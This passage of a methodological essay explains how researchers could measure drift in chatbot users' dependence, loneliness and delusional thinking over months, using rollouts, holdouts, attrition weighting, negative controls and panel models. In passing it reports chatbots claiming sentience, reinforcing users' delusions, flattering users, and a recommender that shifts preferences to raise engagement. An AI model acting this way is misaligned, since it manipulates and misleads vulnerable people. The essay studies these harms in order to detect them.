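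The recommended paths were on average less partisan than the real ones, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. The recommender therefore seems to have moderated what these people watched. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right content within about 30 videos, while the homepage took longer.

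A similar audit could copy Irene's account as it stood in April and let a simulated user accept every suggestion the chatbot made. If the simulated user came to ask for decisions every day and the real Irene did not, the chatbot would be encouraging dependence and she would be resisting it. If only the real Irene did so, the change would be coming from her. A further test, based on the second experiment, would give the copied account only neutral requests and count how many it takes before the old memories stop affecting the replies.

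The method is harder to apply to a chatbot, because a YouTube bot only has to click on a video, whereas a simulated Irene has to write. The method is also limited on YouTube, because the real users had been watching recommended videos for months or years before the experiment began. If those recommendations had changed their tastes, the comparison would count the result as the users' own preference. The study is therefore good evidence of what the recommender did once the experiment began, but weaker evidence of how it had changed people over the years before.

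### Choosing a baseline

In one attempt to solve this problem, Carroll and colleagues used a random recommender to approximate an ideal comparison with people who could see and consider everything on offer.

Their simulations also show why satisfaction is a poor baseline. One recommender learned to maximize long-term engagement and pushed simulated users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. It scored 7.49 for engagement when judged by the users' new preferences, but −0.08 by their original ones. A version with a penalty for shifting preferences scored 5.28 and 6.21 on the same two measures, so a company that looked only at current engagement would have chosen the first system.

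The simulated users were designed to be open to this kind of influence, so the numbers don't measure how often it happens in practice. But they illustrate a risk in using thumbs-up ratings to judge drift. If six months of flattering replies have changed what Irene wants from a chatbot, her ratings in June will partly reflect that change.

### Staggered rollouts and memory holdouts

Random assignment can supply a fairer baseline. In a staggered rollout, a company introduces a feature to different users at different times. Suppose it randomly gives half its users memory in March and the other half in June:

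| | Dependent requests in February | Dependent requests in May |
|---|---|---|
| Memory from March | 3% | 6% |
| Memory from June | 3% | 5% |

The effect of memory by May is (6 − 3) − (5 − 3), or 1 percentage point. The 2-point rise in the second group captures everything that affected both groups, including the new model in April. The order in which people get memory has to be random, because if paying customers or people in one country get it first, events particular to them could produce the same extra point.

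The comparison ends in June, when everyone has memory. A holdout can last longer, and ideally it starts with each person's first conversation. Starting then avoids the problem with the YouTube bots, because neither group has a history that memory has already shaped. The analysis should compare people by the group they were assigned to, even if some people assigned memory switch it off.

A large service could run this experiment on a tiny fraction of its users. Suppose 2.0% of people without memory make at least one seriously dependent request in a month, and the company wants to detect a rise to 2.2% among people with memory. With a perfect classifier, it would need about 80,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To separate the effects of memory from those of a new model, it could randomize both, creating four groups.

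Qiu and colleagues point out that AI companies are best placed to run randomized studies of this kind. They suggest that outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for a random half of volunteers. The extension could, for instance, remove the closing suggestions to test how many later requests depend on them, but it couldn't easily remove the influence of memory from the rest of the reply.

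A holdout alone doesn't show whether users have changed, because those whose chatbot has memory might make more dependent requests only because its replies encourage them. To find out, the company could give both groups the same chatbot without memory for a few weeks and compare their opening messages. If the difference between the groups disappeared, it was probably a response to the chatbot's replies, but if it lasted, users had carried the habit with them. The company would have to ignore the first few days, since people who had just lost a chatbot that remembered them might be upset, as Replika's users were after its update.

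## Self-selection, departures and life events

Few chatbot users are in a randomized holdout. Irene chose to leave memory on and to chat in the evenings, and she kept using the product when others quit. Because of such self-selection, heavy and light users differ from the start, as do people who leave memory on and people who turn it off. A later difference between such groups may therefore have nothing to do with the chatbot.

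### Lonely people may choose companionship

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. Their paper, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, first circulated as *The Rise of AI Companions* and appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use the service mainly for companionship and more willing to share personal matters with it.

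People who used chatbots mainly for companionship also had lower well-being, especially if they disclosed a lot. They scored an estimated 0.28 lower than other users at an average level of disclosure, and 0.66 lower at one standard deviation above average. At one standard deviation below average, they scored slightly higher. But only about 133 people named companionship as their main use. When the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots instead, the link with disclosure was not statistically significant.

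Selection alone could produce results like these. Suppose well-being depends only on close ties and chatbots have no effect on it:

| | Few close ties | Many close ties |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Well-being score | 4 | 5 |
| Number who use a chatbot for companionship | 200 | 50 |

The companionship users average 4.2 and everyone else averages 4.5, even though no chatbot has made anyone feel worse. Disclosure could work the same way, because people in distress have more to disclose. In the donated chats, 61% of high-disclosure conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts.

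Zhang and colleagues accept that a one-time survey cannot establish causation. Stanford HAI was less careful in its announcement, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, which quotes Diyi Yang, whose laboratory ran the study, as saying that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". That may be true, but the survey cannot show it because it did not follow anyone over time.

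Comparing people with equally large social networks should remove some of the selection. The estimated gap for companionship was 0.48 in a model that included how intensively people used the service, and 0.22 in one that included network size instead. But network size may explain little of that drop, because the gap was 0.28 in a third model that included disclosure and neither of the other two variables. The researchers measured network size with two questions, which would miss depression or a recent loss. And if chatbots had led some people to lose friends, adjusting for network size would hide part of the harm.

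Phang and colleagues found a clearer case of selection. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, most of their emotional-cue classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. Their trial, which assigned people to voice or text, found no clear evidence that voice led to more cues. They concluded that people who want emotional engagement choose voice. The trial's set tasks and five-minute daily minimum may have muted any effect of voice, but they probably would not have hidden a tenfold one.

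If selection is the whole explanation, the gap between two groups should exist from their first conversations and stay about the same size. A gap that opens later is better evidence of drift, but it isn't proof, because people who are already becoming lonelier may be the ones who turn to AI for companionship. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, found some evidence that loneliness and AI companionship influence each other. Selection is also unlikely to explain everything, because in a study of 12,365 people described by Fortune (2026), those assigned to chat with AI became lonelier than a control group.

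### Departures

Suppose a service has 200 users. In one group of 100, 10% of each user's requests are dependent, and in the other group of 100, 2% are. The average across users is 6%. If half of the second group leaves, the average rises to (100 × 10 + 50 × 2) / 150, or 7.3%, although nobody's requests have changed.

The sign of attrition is that the average rises while the figure for the people who stay remains level. Counting only those people, both before and after, gives 7.3% each time and removes the false rise.

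But that remedy fails if people leave because of drift. Suppose 20 of 100 users go from 2% to 10% and the rest stay at 2%. The true average rise is 1.6 points. If 10 of the 20 become alarmed and quit, the average rise among the 90 who remain is 0.9 points.

Weighting can help. Each person who stays counts in proportion to

weight = 1 / (probability of staying, given what was known beforehand)

In the first example, each remaining member of the 2% group had a 50% chance of staying and so counts twice. The weighted average is (100 × 10 + 50 × 2 × 2) / 200, which is again 6%. The method assumes that people who left resemble those with the same recorded characteristics who stayed. It would not correct the second example if the 20 looked like everyone else until they began to drift.

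In one follow-up of Character.AI users, some people left the study and others left the product. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people for *Living with AI Companions* and heard back from 439 about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using the service. The odds of continuing nearly doubled with each additional standard deviation of intensity at the start (odds ratio 1.95). If a user of average intensity had a 75% chance of continuing, someone one standard deviation above would have had about an 85% chance, and someone one below about 61%.

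Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbot in companion-like terms rose from 173 to 217, or from 52% to 66%. If we count the 108 who quit as having no companion on the service, the later figure is 217 of 439, or 49%, which is close to the 51% in the original survey. Companionship may therefore have become more common among people who kept using Character.AI without becoming more common among everyone who started.

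The 743 people who never answered are harder to account for. The researchers used a model to estimate how strongly unmeasured reasons for answering correlate with later engagement. The correlations were between 0.29 and 0.37, which suggests that the people who answered were more engaged than one would predict from their first survey alone.

### Life events

A bereavement or a break-up like Irene's in March can increase both someone's use of a chatbot and their need for support. Comparing Irene with her earlier self does not solve this problem, because the break-up changed her circumstances too.

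A life event should cause a sudden rise in a user's requests when it happens, however long they have used the AI. Its effects should also show up outside the chatbot, for example in sleep, spending or time with friends. Researchers can ask people when major events happened and check whether the rise in requests began before or after those dates.

There is some evidence against a simple version of this explanation. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long survey by Folk and Dunn in which break-ups, relocations, new relationships and new children were not followed by more social use of chatbots. People who went through a break-up did feel less socially connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more.

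The surveys were four months apart, however, so a burst of chatting right after a break-up could have ended before the next survey. Fewer than half the participants (979 of 2,149) completed all four surveys, and people going through an upheaval may be particularly likely to miss one.

### Regression to the mean

People picked at an unusually high moment tend to score lower later, even if nothing has happened to them. If a measure has the same average and spread on both occasions, and a correlation of r between them:

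expected later score = average + r × (first score − average)

Suppose the average user's share of dependent requests is 5% and r is 0.6. If we pick people because their share was 25% one month, we should expect them to average 17% the next.

Regression to the mean could affect OpenAI's study of heavy voice users. Phang and colleagues admitted people on a day when they ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages, then followed them. They acknowledge that admitting people only after heavy use may have biased some of the results. They do not attribute the mostly flat or falling emotional cues to regression to the mean, but the design makes some decline likely. The size of that decline is uncertain because they chose people for the number of messages, not for emotional content. Regression to the mean would lower the cues only if people's busiest days were also unusually emotional.

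Even one unusual day at the start can tilt a trend. Suppose a user's conversations trigger a classifier 30% of the time on the day of entry and 5% of the time on each of the next 13 days. A straight line fitted to all 14 days falls from about 11% to 2%, although the rate is constant after the first day.

Data from before the entry day can show whether this happened. If the entry day was just a peak, the user's cues should have been lower before it as well as after. OpenAI could also have dropped the first week after entry, or calculated the same slopes for the randomly chosen voice users it had recruited for comparison.

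A similar explanation may apply to the trial in the same paper. People who socialized less at the start used the chatbot slightly more, and people who used it more tended to socialize less by the end. Yet people who started with low socialization tended to socialize more by the end. Phang and colleagues suggest this may be regression to the mean, and on all four of their well-being measures, high scores tended to fall and low ones to rise.

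### Studying only long-term users

Admitting only long-term users, as InVivoGPT did, creates the opposite bias. Suppose this kind of request makes up 2% of what each of 100 newcomers asks. After a year, the share is still 2% for 50 of them, has risen to 6% for 30, and has fallen to zero for 20 who lost interest. The average across all 100 has risen by 0.8 points. If the 20 have also stopped using the chatbot, a study that recruits only year-long users will find a rise of 1.5 points.

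Zhang and colleagues included only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month, and half had used it for over a year. Those who had used it longer reported more intensive use, which the researchers considered consistent with a cycle in which use encourages further use. But in the later follow-up, lighter users were more likely to quit. Their departure would raise average use among the remaining long-standing users even if nobody's use had increased.

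The same bias can make a product look better for people than it is. In the original survey, more intensive users reported higher well-being, and one possible reason is that people who felt worse after heavy use had already left. A study should enrol everyone at their first conversation and report what happened to those who stopped.

### Comparing people before they start

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to deal with several of these problems at once. They collected Reddit posts by people who mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep", covering the year before and the year after each person's first post in a Replika forum. They compared these users with people who posted about general chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who had not posted about AI. The last group had no starting date, so the researchers gave them placebo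 dates with the same spread as the real ones.

They then matched Replika users with comparison users on posting activity, vocabulary and earlier signs of grief, loneliness and depression, which left 1,984 Replika users. As in a staggered rollout, they subtracted the comparison users' change from the Replika users' change.

The share of posts that sounded lonely rose by about half a percentage point relative to each comparison group, and signs of suicidal thinking rose too.

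These differences reflect an effect of Replika only if the groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. Yuan and colleagues checked that assumption using earlier trends, but a partner's death a week before someone installs Replika would hardly affect those trends. They name grief as a common motive for using companions, and one person they interviewed had lost a partner. Some people may also have used Replika for months before posting about it, in which case their "before" year would include some of that use.

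Matching can also introduce regression to the mean. The study's averages suggest that lonely language barely changed among Replika users and fell in the comparison groups. If most Reddit users sound less lonely than Replika users, the Reddit users matched to them may have been having an unusually lonely year and would probably have recovered anyway.

People who will adopt a product later are often a better comparison than people who never will, because they are also the kind of people who adopt it. This works like a staggered rollout, except that users choose when to switch memory on, so the comparison is reliable only if their timing is unrelated to need. Later adopters' requests before they switch offer a partial check on this. If people who switch memory on in June start making more dependent requests in May, need is probably driving the switch.

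### Unrelated requests as negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the suspected cause should not affect but that is subject to the same sources of bias as the outcome being studied (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026, *Negative controls and how to use them*). To test whether break-ups explain a link between memory and dependent requests, a researcher could count questions about ending a tenancy or dividing household bills. A break-up is likely to increase these questions, but there is no obvious reason why memory would. If they also rise among people who switch memory on, life events probably explain some of the rise in dependent requests.

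Questions about the weather would make a poor control here. Neither memory nor a break-up should affect them, so a researcher who found no change in them would learn nothing about break-ups.

Different biases need different controls. Once a chatbot has stored the fact that Irene no longer rings her friend, she has less reason to mention it, and a classifier may miss her isolation. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* explains that a control for detection bias must be subject to the same factors that determine whether the outcome is detected. Mentions of Irene's job might work as a control, because the chatbot's memory won't change her job but gives her less reason to mention it. If people whose chatbots have memory mention their jobs less often, they are probably leaving out other facts too.

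Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what they will count as no effect. Even then, as *Negative controls* points out, two opposite biases can cancel out so that a control shows no effect, and an apparent effect on a control may come from measurement error instead of a hidden common cause.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Researchers can also calculate how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain a result. Suppose people with memory are 1.5 times as likely to make a dependent request as similar people without it. Let a be how many times more common the hidden cause is among people with memory, and b how many times more likely it makes a dependent request. The largest ratio it could create by itself is

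a × b / (a + b − 1)

If break-ups were twice as common among people with memory and tripled the chance of a dependent request, the bias factor would be 2 × 3 / (2 + 3 − 1), or 1.5, just enough to explain the whole result. If the two ratios were equal, each would have to be about 2.4 to explain it.

This bound is a worst case, and rare events produce ratios well below it. If 4% of people with memory and 2% of people without it had recently been through a break-up, the same doubling and tripling would produce a ratio of only 1.04. A common condition such as long-term loneliness would more plausibly explain a large difference. The bound covers only hidden causes, not a faulty classifier or selective departures.

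### Why adjusting for hours of use can mislead

Although heavy users differ from light users, comparing only people who use a chatbot for the same number of hours is a mistake if the feature under study affects those hours. If memory makes Irene chat more, and chatting more makes her more dependent, then holding hours constant removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

Self-selection into heavy use can also create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose a company assigns memory at random and memory has no effect on dependence. Half of the users are lonely, and 10% of their requests show dependence, compared with 2% for the rest. Only the lonely users become heavy users without memory, but everyone does with it. Heavy users would then average 10% without memory and 6% with it, so memory would seem to reduce dependence.

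| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 6% | 6% |
| Heavy users only | 10% | 6% |

Among heavy users, memory appears to reduce dependence by 4 points. In fact it has only brought less lonely people into the group.

Something similar may have happened in OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab. Phang and colleagues reported that people assigned to voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people assigned to text "when controlling for usage duration". But duration was measured after the assignment and may have been affected by it. The heaviest tenth of users came most often from the group given an engaging voice and no set task. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the same trial, reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

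In the Character.AI follow-up, Zhang and colleagues found no direct link between intensity of use at the start and well-being a year later, after adjusting for intensity at the later date. This adjusted result does not show that early use was harmless, because early use may affect well-being by leading to more use. They found a small negative indirect association through later use. But they measured later use and later well-being in the same survey, so low well-being could have led to the heavier use.

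Researchers can safely adjust for hours of use in the month before someone gets memory, because memory cannot have affected those hours. They can report later hours separately, as an outcome memory may have changed.

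## Detecting a small group whose requests escalate

Suppose 10% of the requests from each of 1,000 users are dependent. Over six months, 20 users rise to 50%, 160 fall to 5% and the other 820 stay the same. The rises and the falls each total 800 percentage points, so the average is still 10%. A company that looks only at the average will find no drift, although half of the requests from those 20 users are now dependent.

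The small average changes in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* could hide a few people whose requests escalate. OpenAI's study of voice users did find a few whose emotional cues rose, while most people's stayed flat or fell. Much of the harm may fall on a small group, because someone whose dependent requests go from 10% to 50% of the total has handed over far more to the AI than someone whose share rises by one point. Even a low rate can mean many conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

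Researchers can sometimes guess which groups of users will show opposing trends. *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (2024) followed social media users from their first comment to their thousandth and grouped them by the year they joined. Users who joined later tended to become more toxic over time, while those who joined earlier tended to become less toxic. Nobody yet knows which characteristic would separate chatbot users whose requests escalate from the rest, so researchers have to start from each person's own trend.

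### Noise in one person's trend

Suppose Irene has four chats a day, and each has a 10% chance of containing a dependent request. That chance never changes. If we fit a straight line to her daily percentages, the typical error in the total change from start to finish is about

√(12 × p × (1 − p) / N)

Here p is her true rate and N is her total number of chats. Over 14 days she has 56 chats, and the typical error is 14 points. If her true rate stays constant, the fitted line will still show a change within 27 points either way in 95% of such fortnights. (The line can drop below zero, although a real rate cannot.) Over 90 days, the range narrows to about 11 points either way.

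Halving the noise takes four times as many chats. We would need about 850 chats, or seven months at Irene's pace, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 5% to 15%. The average donor to InVivoGPT had 461 chats in total.

Real chats are even noisier because those on the same day tend to be about the same thing. After a quarrel, all four of the day's chats may be about it. If chats on the same day have a correlation of 0.5, the 14-day range widens from 27 points to 43.

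The number of false positives grows with the number of users. Among 3,000 people with no trend, a standard 5% test will label about 75 as rising and another 75 as falling. If the test ignores the clumping just described, it will label about 320 as rising.

If 30 of the 3,000 users really do rise by 27 points in a fortnight, the test will flag about half of them, even without clumping. It will also flag 74 users whose requests haven't changed, so five out of six flags will be wrong. A stricter test could keep the chance of even one false alarm among the 3,000 to 5%, but it would require an apparent change of about 60 points and so miss nearly all of the 30.

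The number of people on the list is more informative than who they are. Chance alone should put 75 people on it, give or take 17. If the list has 120, some of them are probably escalating, though researchers can't tell which. To allow for clumping, researchers can shuffle the order of each user's days, keeping each day's chats together, and count how many people make the list in the shuffled data. If moods last for weeks, they should shuffle whole weeks instead.

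### Better estimates for individuals

Shrinkage pulls each person's estimate towards the average, and it pulls harder when the person's data are noisy:

shrunken change = average + B × (measured change − average)

B = T² / (T² + S²)

T is the spread (standard deviation) of true changes across users, and S is the noise in one person's measured change. Suppose the average change is zero and T is 5 points. If a user's measured rise over 14 days is 27 points, the estimate of their true rise is about 3 points. If the same rise were measured over 90 days, with the same T, the estimate would be 12 points because S would be smaller.

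Mehta and colleagues used a form of shrinkage in their model of delusional chats. They gave each of their 19 participants a separate strength of influence but assumed that these strengths came from a shared distribution. They report that the chatbot's influence on people varied less from person to person (a standard deviation of 0.62) than people's influence on the chatbot (2.39). But the chatbot's average influence was also much smaller, at 1.25 against 5.68. Relative to those averages, its influence varied slightly more, at 50% versus 42%. The smaller standard deviation is therefore not evidence that people are about equally susceptible, and 19 people are too few to measure such differences well.

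Ordinary shrinkage works badly when escalation is rare, because it assumes that true changes follow a bell curve. If 99% of users don't change and 1% rise by 30 points, T, the standard deviation of true changes, is only about 3 points. Even when a 14-day measurement correctly shows that someone rose by 30 points, shrinkage reduces the estimate to less than 2.

A growth mixture model is better suited to detecting a small group whose requests escalate. It assumes that users belong to a few groups, each with its own starting level and course over time, and estimates the probability that each user belongs to each group. Researchers fit the model with different numbers of groups and compare the results. They also check entropy, which is 1 when the model assigns every user to a group with certainty and close to 0 when each user is about equally likely to belong to any group.

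*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) used this method to track the symptoms of people who used a mental health chatbot, with seven surveys over 12 months. One version of the model also grouped people by which surveys they had missed, which is a sensible way to handle dropout. That version's entropy was 0.67, which the researchers considered poor separation. The study started with 299 people, so a group of 1% would have had three members. These models can also split a single skewed distribution into groups that don't exist.

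A straight line may not describe how a person's requests change. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) sorted simulated conversations into four patterns: low risk, gradual escalation, early escalation, and recovery, in which risk rises and then declines. A line fitted to a recovery can be as flat as one fitted to a low-risk conversation. The audit scored the chatbot's behaviour towards simulated users, so it doesn't show how often real people follow each pattern. Researchers could still look for the same patterns in their logs.

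Whichever method researchers use, they need to check the people it flags on new data. In the earlier example, the test flagged 15 people whose requests were really escalating and 74 whose requests were not. If researchers repeat the test on the next 14 days, only about two of the 74 will be flagged again by chance. About half of the 15 will be flagged again if their requests keep escalating at the same pace. Four out of five people flagged twice will then be real cases, but the two tests will have missed 22 of the 30 people whose requests were escalating.

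A follow-up test should check whether a person's rate is still higher than before, because someone who has risen to a high level and stayed there would fail a second test for rising. Data from an earlier month would be a fairer baseline than the first days of the fortnight in which they qualified, since unusually low scores on those days helped them to qualify. A quicker check is to select people using their odd-numbered chats and test them on the even-numbered ones, but one bad fortnight would show up in both halves, so this check can't show that the change lasted.

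### How many users a rare sign requires

A company may care less about gradual slopes than about a rare and serious sign, such as a message in which someone says that they can't cope without the chatbot. Suppose the share of users who show the sign in a given week rises from 0.15% to 0.20%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a 5% test, the number of users needed in each period is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

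With p₁ = 0.0015 and p₂ = 0.0020, this comes to about 110,000 in each period, even with a perfect classifier.

A panel of 2,000 people would contain about three cases in the first period and four in the second. Even though prevalence had risen by a third, the second count would have a 43% chance of being no higher than the first.

Following the same people reduces the sample needed if the sign tends to persist. If half of those who show it in the first period still show it in the second, about 63,000 people would be enough. That is still far more than any academic panel is likely to recruit, but it is a small sample for a large AI company. Outside researchers can use panels to study common changes, such as a gradual rise in requests for advice, but they will mostly depend on the companies to study rare signs.

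### Escalation within a conversation

Researchers know more about escalation within single conversations, which they can study without linking a person's chats. Sharma and colleagues looked at how conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential developed:

| Potential for | Conversations | Summaries coded | Most common course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 7,200 | 132 | Escalating |
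| Value judgment distortion | 7,883 | 141 | Stable |
| Action distortion | 13,172 | 235 | Stable, though a substantial number escalated |

In one group of severe conversations, users began with a suspicion that someone was watching them. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, they built it into an elaborate plot, while Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. In conversations about values and actions, users more often repeated the same kind of request. Someone might ask what to text a partner, send the message, and come back for the next one.

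The difference is plausible because a false belief can grow with each confirmation, while a request for a script can recur without escalating. But the evidence is coarse, because Claude Opus 4.5 used a written summary of each group of similar conversations to classify how they developed. Each reality distortion summary covered about 55 conversations, all of which counted as escalating if the summary described escalation. The researchers also noticed during development that the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations.

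The finding also covers only conversations that qualified as moderate or severe. A conversation that starts innocently and ends in delusion will probably qualify, but one that stays innocent will not. The finding therefore doesn't mean that most conversations about suspicions escalate.

The chatbot may also drive much of the escalation. In the logs that Mehta and colleagues analyzed, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages nearly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, which was the strongest influence on average. They raised the odds that the user would endorse one by about half. A new chat might interrupt the chatbot's influence on itself, unless stored memory carried the delusion over.

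Extreme requests don't always build up gradually. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that toxicity was often high at the start, because users asked for toxic content outright, and that later messages were often milder. Many users left after a refusal, and others continued with requests such as "Tell me more", which look harmless on their own. Scoring each message separately could therefore make it look as if these users were calming down.

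A person's requests can be stable within a conversation and still drift over months. If Irene asks the AI to make four decisions for her in one chat in June, her requests are stable within that chat, but in January she didn't ask it to make any.

### The chat logs of people with delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on severe cases. It covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people, the same group that Mehta and colleagues later modelled. Some came through a support group, the Human Line Project, and others through a survey or journalists. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion.

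They coded the messages in four steps:

1. They read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes for what users and chatbots did, which they later reduced to 28. Examples are a user expressing romantic interest and a chatbot claiming to be sentient.
2. Gemini 3 Flash read each message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted.
3. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes. For harm-related codes and a few others, the threshold was 9.
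4. People checked 560 labels, and Gemini agreed with the majority of them 77.9% of the time. Two researchers also read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its own. Every participant treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. It was over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Moore and colleagues controlled for each message's position in the conversation, but they acknowledge that romance could be a result of heavy engagement as well as a cause.

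The study measures what happened in the conversations but doesn't estimate how each person's requests changed from month to month. The individual stories do include escalation. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Another died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. But many of the logs don't cover the person's whole history with chatbots, so they may omit earlier, ordinary requests.

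### What samples chosen for harm can show

These logs show that severe cases exist and what they look like. Researchers can also test safeguards by replaying these real conversations and checking whether a classifier would have caught the problem early.

Moore and colleagues' sample cannot show how common such cases are or which early signs predict harm, because everyone in it was harmed. All 19 participants expressed friendship or affection for the chatbot, but this would be a poor predictor if many unharmed users did the same. Suppose that one user in 10,000 develops a delusion, and that all of these people express affection first, as do 20% of other users. Only about one in 2,000 affectionate users would then develop a delusion. Moore and colleagues say that their codes can occur in conversations without delusions and shouldn't be used to identify delusional ones.

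A comparison group would help a lot. Researchers could apply the 28 codes to donated histories from ordinary long-term users, then compare people in the two groups who had used the AI a similar amount. They could also compare each participant's last month before the delusions began with the month before that. A sign that appeared only shortly before the delusions, and seldom in the comparison group, would be worth acting on.

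Several papers on delusions draw on the same few people, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people about how their experiences developed. Some of the nine were probably also among the 19 participants studied by Moore and colleagues, who mention interviewing many of them. The interviews can show what was happening outside the chat, but people who now regard an episode as a spiral may remember its beginning differently from how they experienced it.

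### Violent, hateful and sexual requests over months

There is less evidence on other extreme requests, and the one study that measured them day by day found a decline. In *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 102 people chatted with role-play characters for a week. The share of message-and-reply pairs flagged for harassment fell from about 8.0% on the first day to 3.8% on the seventh, and the share flagged for violence fell from 11.6% to 8.8%. Hate, self-harm and sexual content stayed below 0.5%, with no clear trend.

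A week is too short to show drift, and the daily averages could hide individuals who moved the other way. All the participants had used companion apps before, so their habits may already have formed. Much of the flagged content was harmless. One example flagged as violent was a fight scene with an anime villain, and one flagged as harassment was a joke about "fat cats" with a version of Spider-Man.

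Deng and colleagues also report that risky content was less frequent but more erratic among psychologically vulnerable participants. Small numbers could explain much of this variability. The most anxious group had 146 flagged pairs in the week, about 21 a day, while the healthy group had 2,226. The researchers measured the stretch of each day's chat between the first and last flag, which will vary a lot by chance when there are so few flags.

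The available studies did not follow the same people over longer periods. In *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues analyzed more than 30,000 companion chats that users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. Some contained verbal abuse, violence or sexually explicit language. But the posts were screenshots averaging about five turns, and users chose which ones to share, so the posts cannot show whether anyone's requests became more extreme over time.

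Research on pornography offers a partial comparison. *Crossing the Line* found a small amount of escalation across all the types of content it studied. It surveyed people only once, and it recommends studies that follow people over time. Even if the result is right, a chatbot that writes whatever the user describes may have a different effect from a fixed library of videos.

Research on extremism has mostly tested how chatbots respond. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) examines their responses at three stages: early exposure to extremist ideas, reinforcement, and a move towards action. This can show whether a chatbot would help someone move from one stage to the next, but not how many users do.

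The evidence on violence planned over months consists of individual cases. An article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. The case doesn't show whether the requests grew more extreme or whether the attacker had violence in mind from the first one.

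## Asking the same people repeatedly: panel surveys

Chat logs could show that Irene began chatting in the evenings in May, but probably not that she used to ring a friend at that hour. In a panel survey, researchers ask the same people the same questions several times, usually weeks or months apart. They can ask Irene how lonely she is, how much time she spends with other people, whether her partner has left and which chatbots she uses. If she moves her evening chats to another company's app, her answers can show that too.

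With a survey, however, researchers don't see the requests. Irene might say that she "sometimes" asks a chatbot for advice, which could mean asking for options or asking it to decide. She might leave out the message she wrote to hurt her sister. If a June survey asks about the past four months, she also has to remember a few questions about a quarrel in March and chats on most evenings in May, and combine them into one answer. Self-reports and counts can also disagree, as they did for disclosure in Google DeepMind's five-day trial.

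A panel survey can show how individuals change because it records who gave each answer. Without that record, a repeated survey shows only how the totals change. For example, RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. That increase could mean that about 6% of young people started and nobody stopped, or that 12% started and 6% stopped.

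### The cross-lagged model

If people who turn to chatbots for company are lonelier than others, either could have led to the other. A cross-lagged model uses repeated surveys to test both directions at once. It has two equations:

loneliness now = a₁ + b₁ × loneliness before + c₁ × chatbot use before + error

chatbot use now = a₂ + b₂ × chatbot use before + c₂ × loneliness before + error

"Before" means the previous survey, or wave. The b terms measure how much loneliness and chatbot use each carry over from one wave to the next. The c terms are the cross-lagged effects. If c₁ is positive, among people who were equally lonely at the last wave, those who used chatbots more then are lonelier now. If c₂ is positive, lonelier people go on to use chatbots more than others who started with the same level of use. If both are positive, loneliness and chatbot use appear to reinforce each other.

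The model can find a loop where none exists. Suppose half of a panel is usually lonely and the other half usually isn't. In any wave, a usually lonely person has an 80% chance of reporting loneliness and, independently, an 80% chance of using a chatbot for company. For everyone else, both chances are 20%. Nothing that happens in one wave affects the next. The share of people who report loneliness in wave 2 will be:

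| Answer in wave 1 | Used a chatbot for company in wave 1 | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 76% | 50% |
| Not lonely | 50% | 24% |

In both rows, chatbot users are 26 percentage points more likely to be lonely later, although chatbots have no effect on anyone. This happens because one answer doesn't fully capture how lonely someone usually is, and chatbot use gives some of the missing information. For the same reason, loneliness will also predict later chatbot use in the model.

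A version with random intercepts removes stable differences between people. It splits each answer into parts:

answer = average for that wave + the person's usual distance from the average + a temporary deviation

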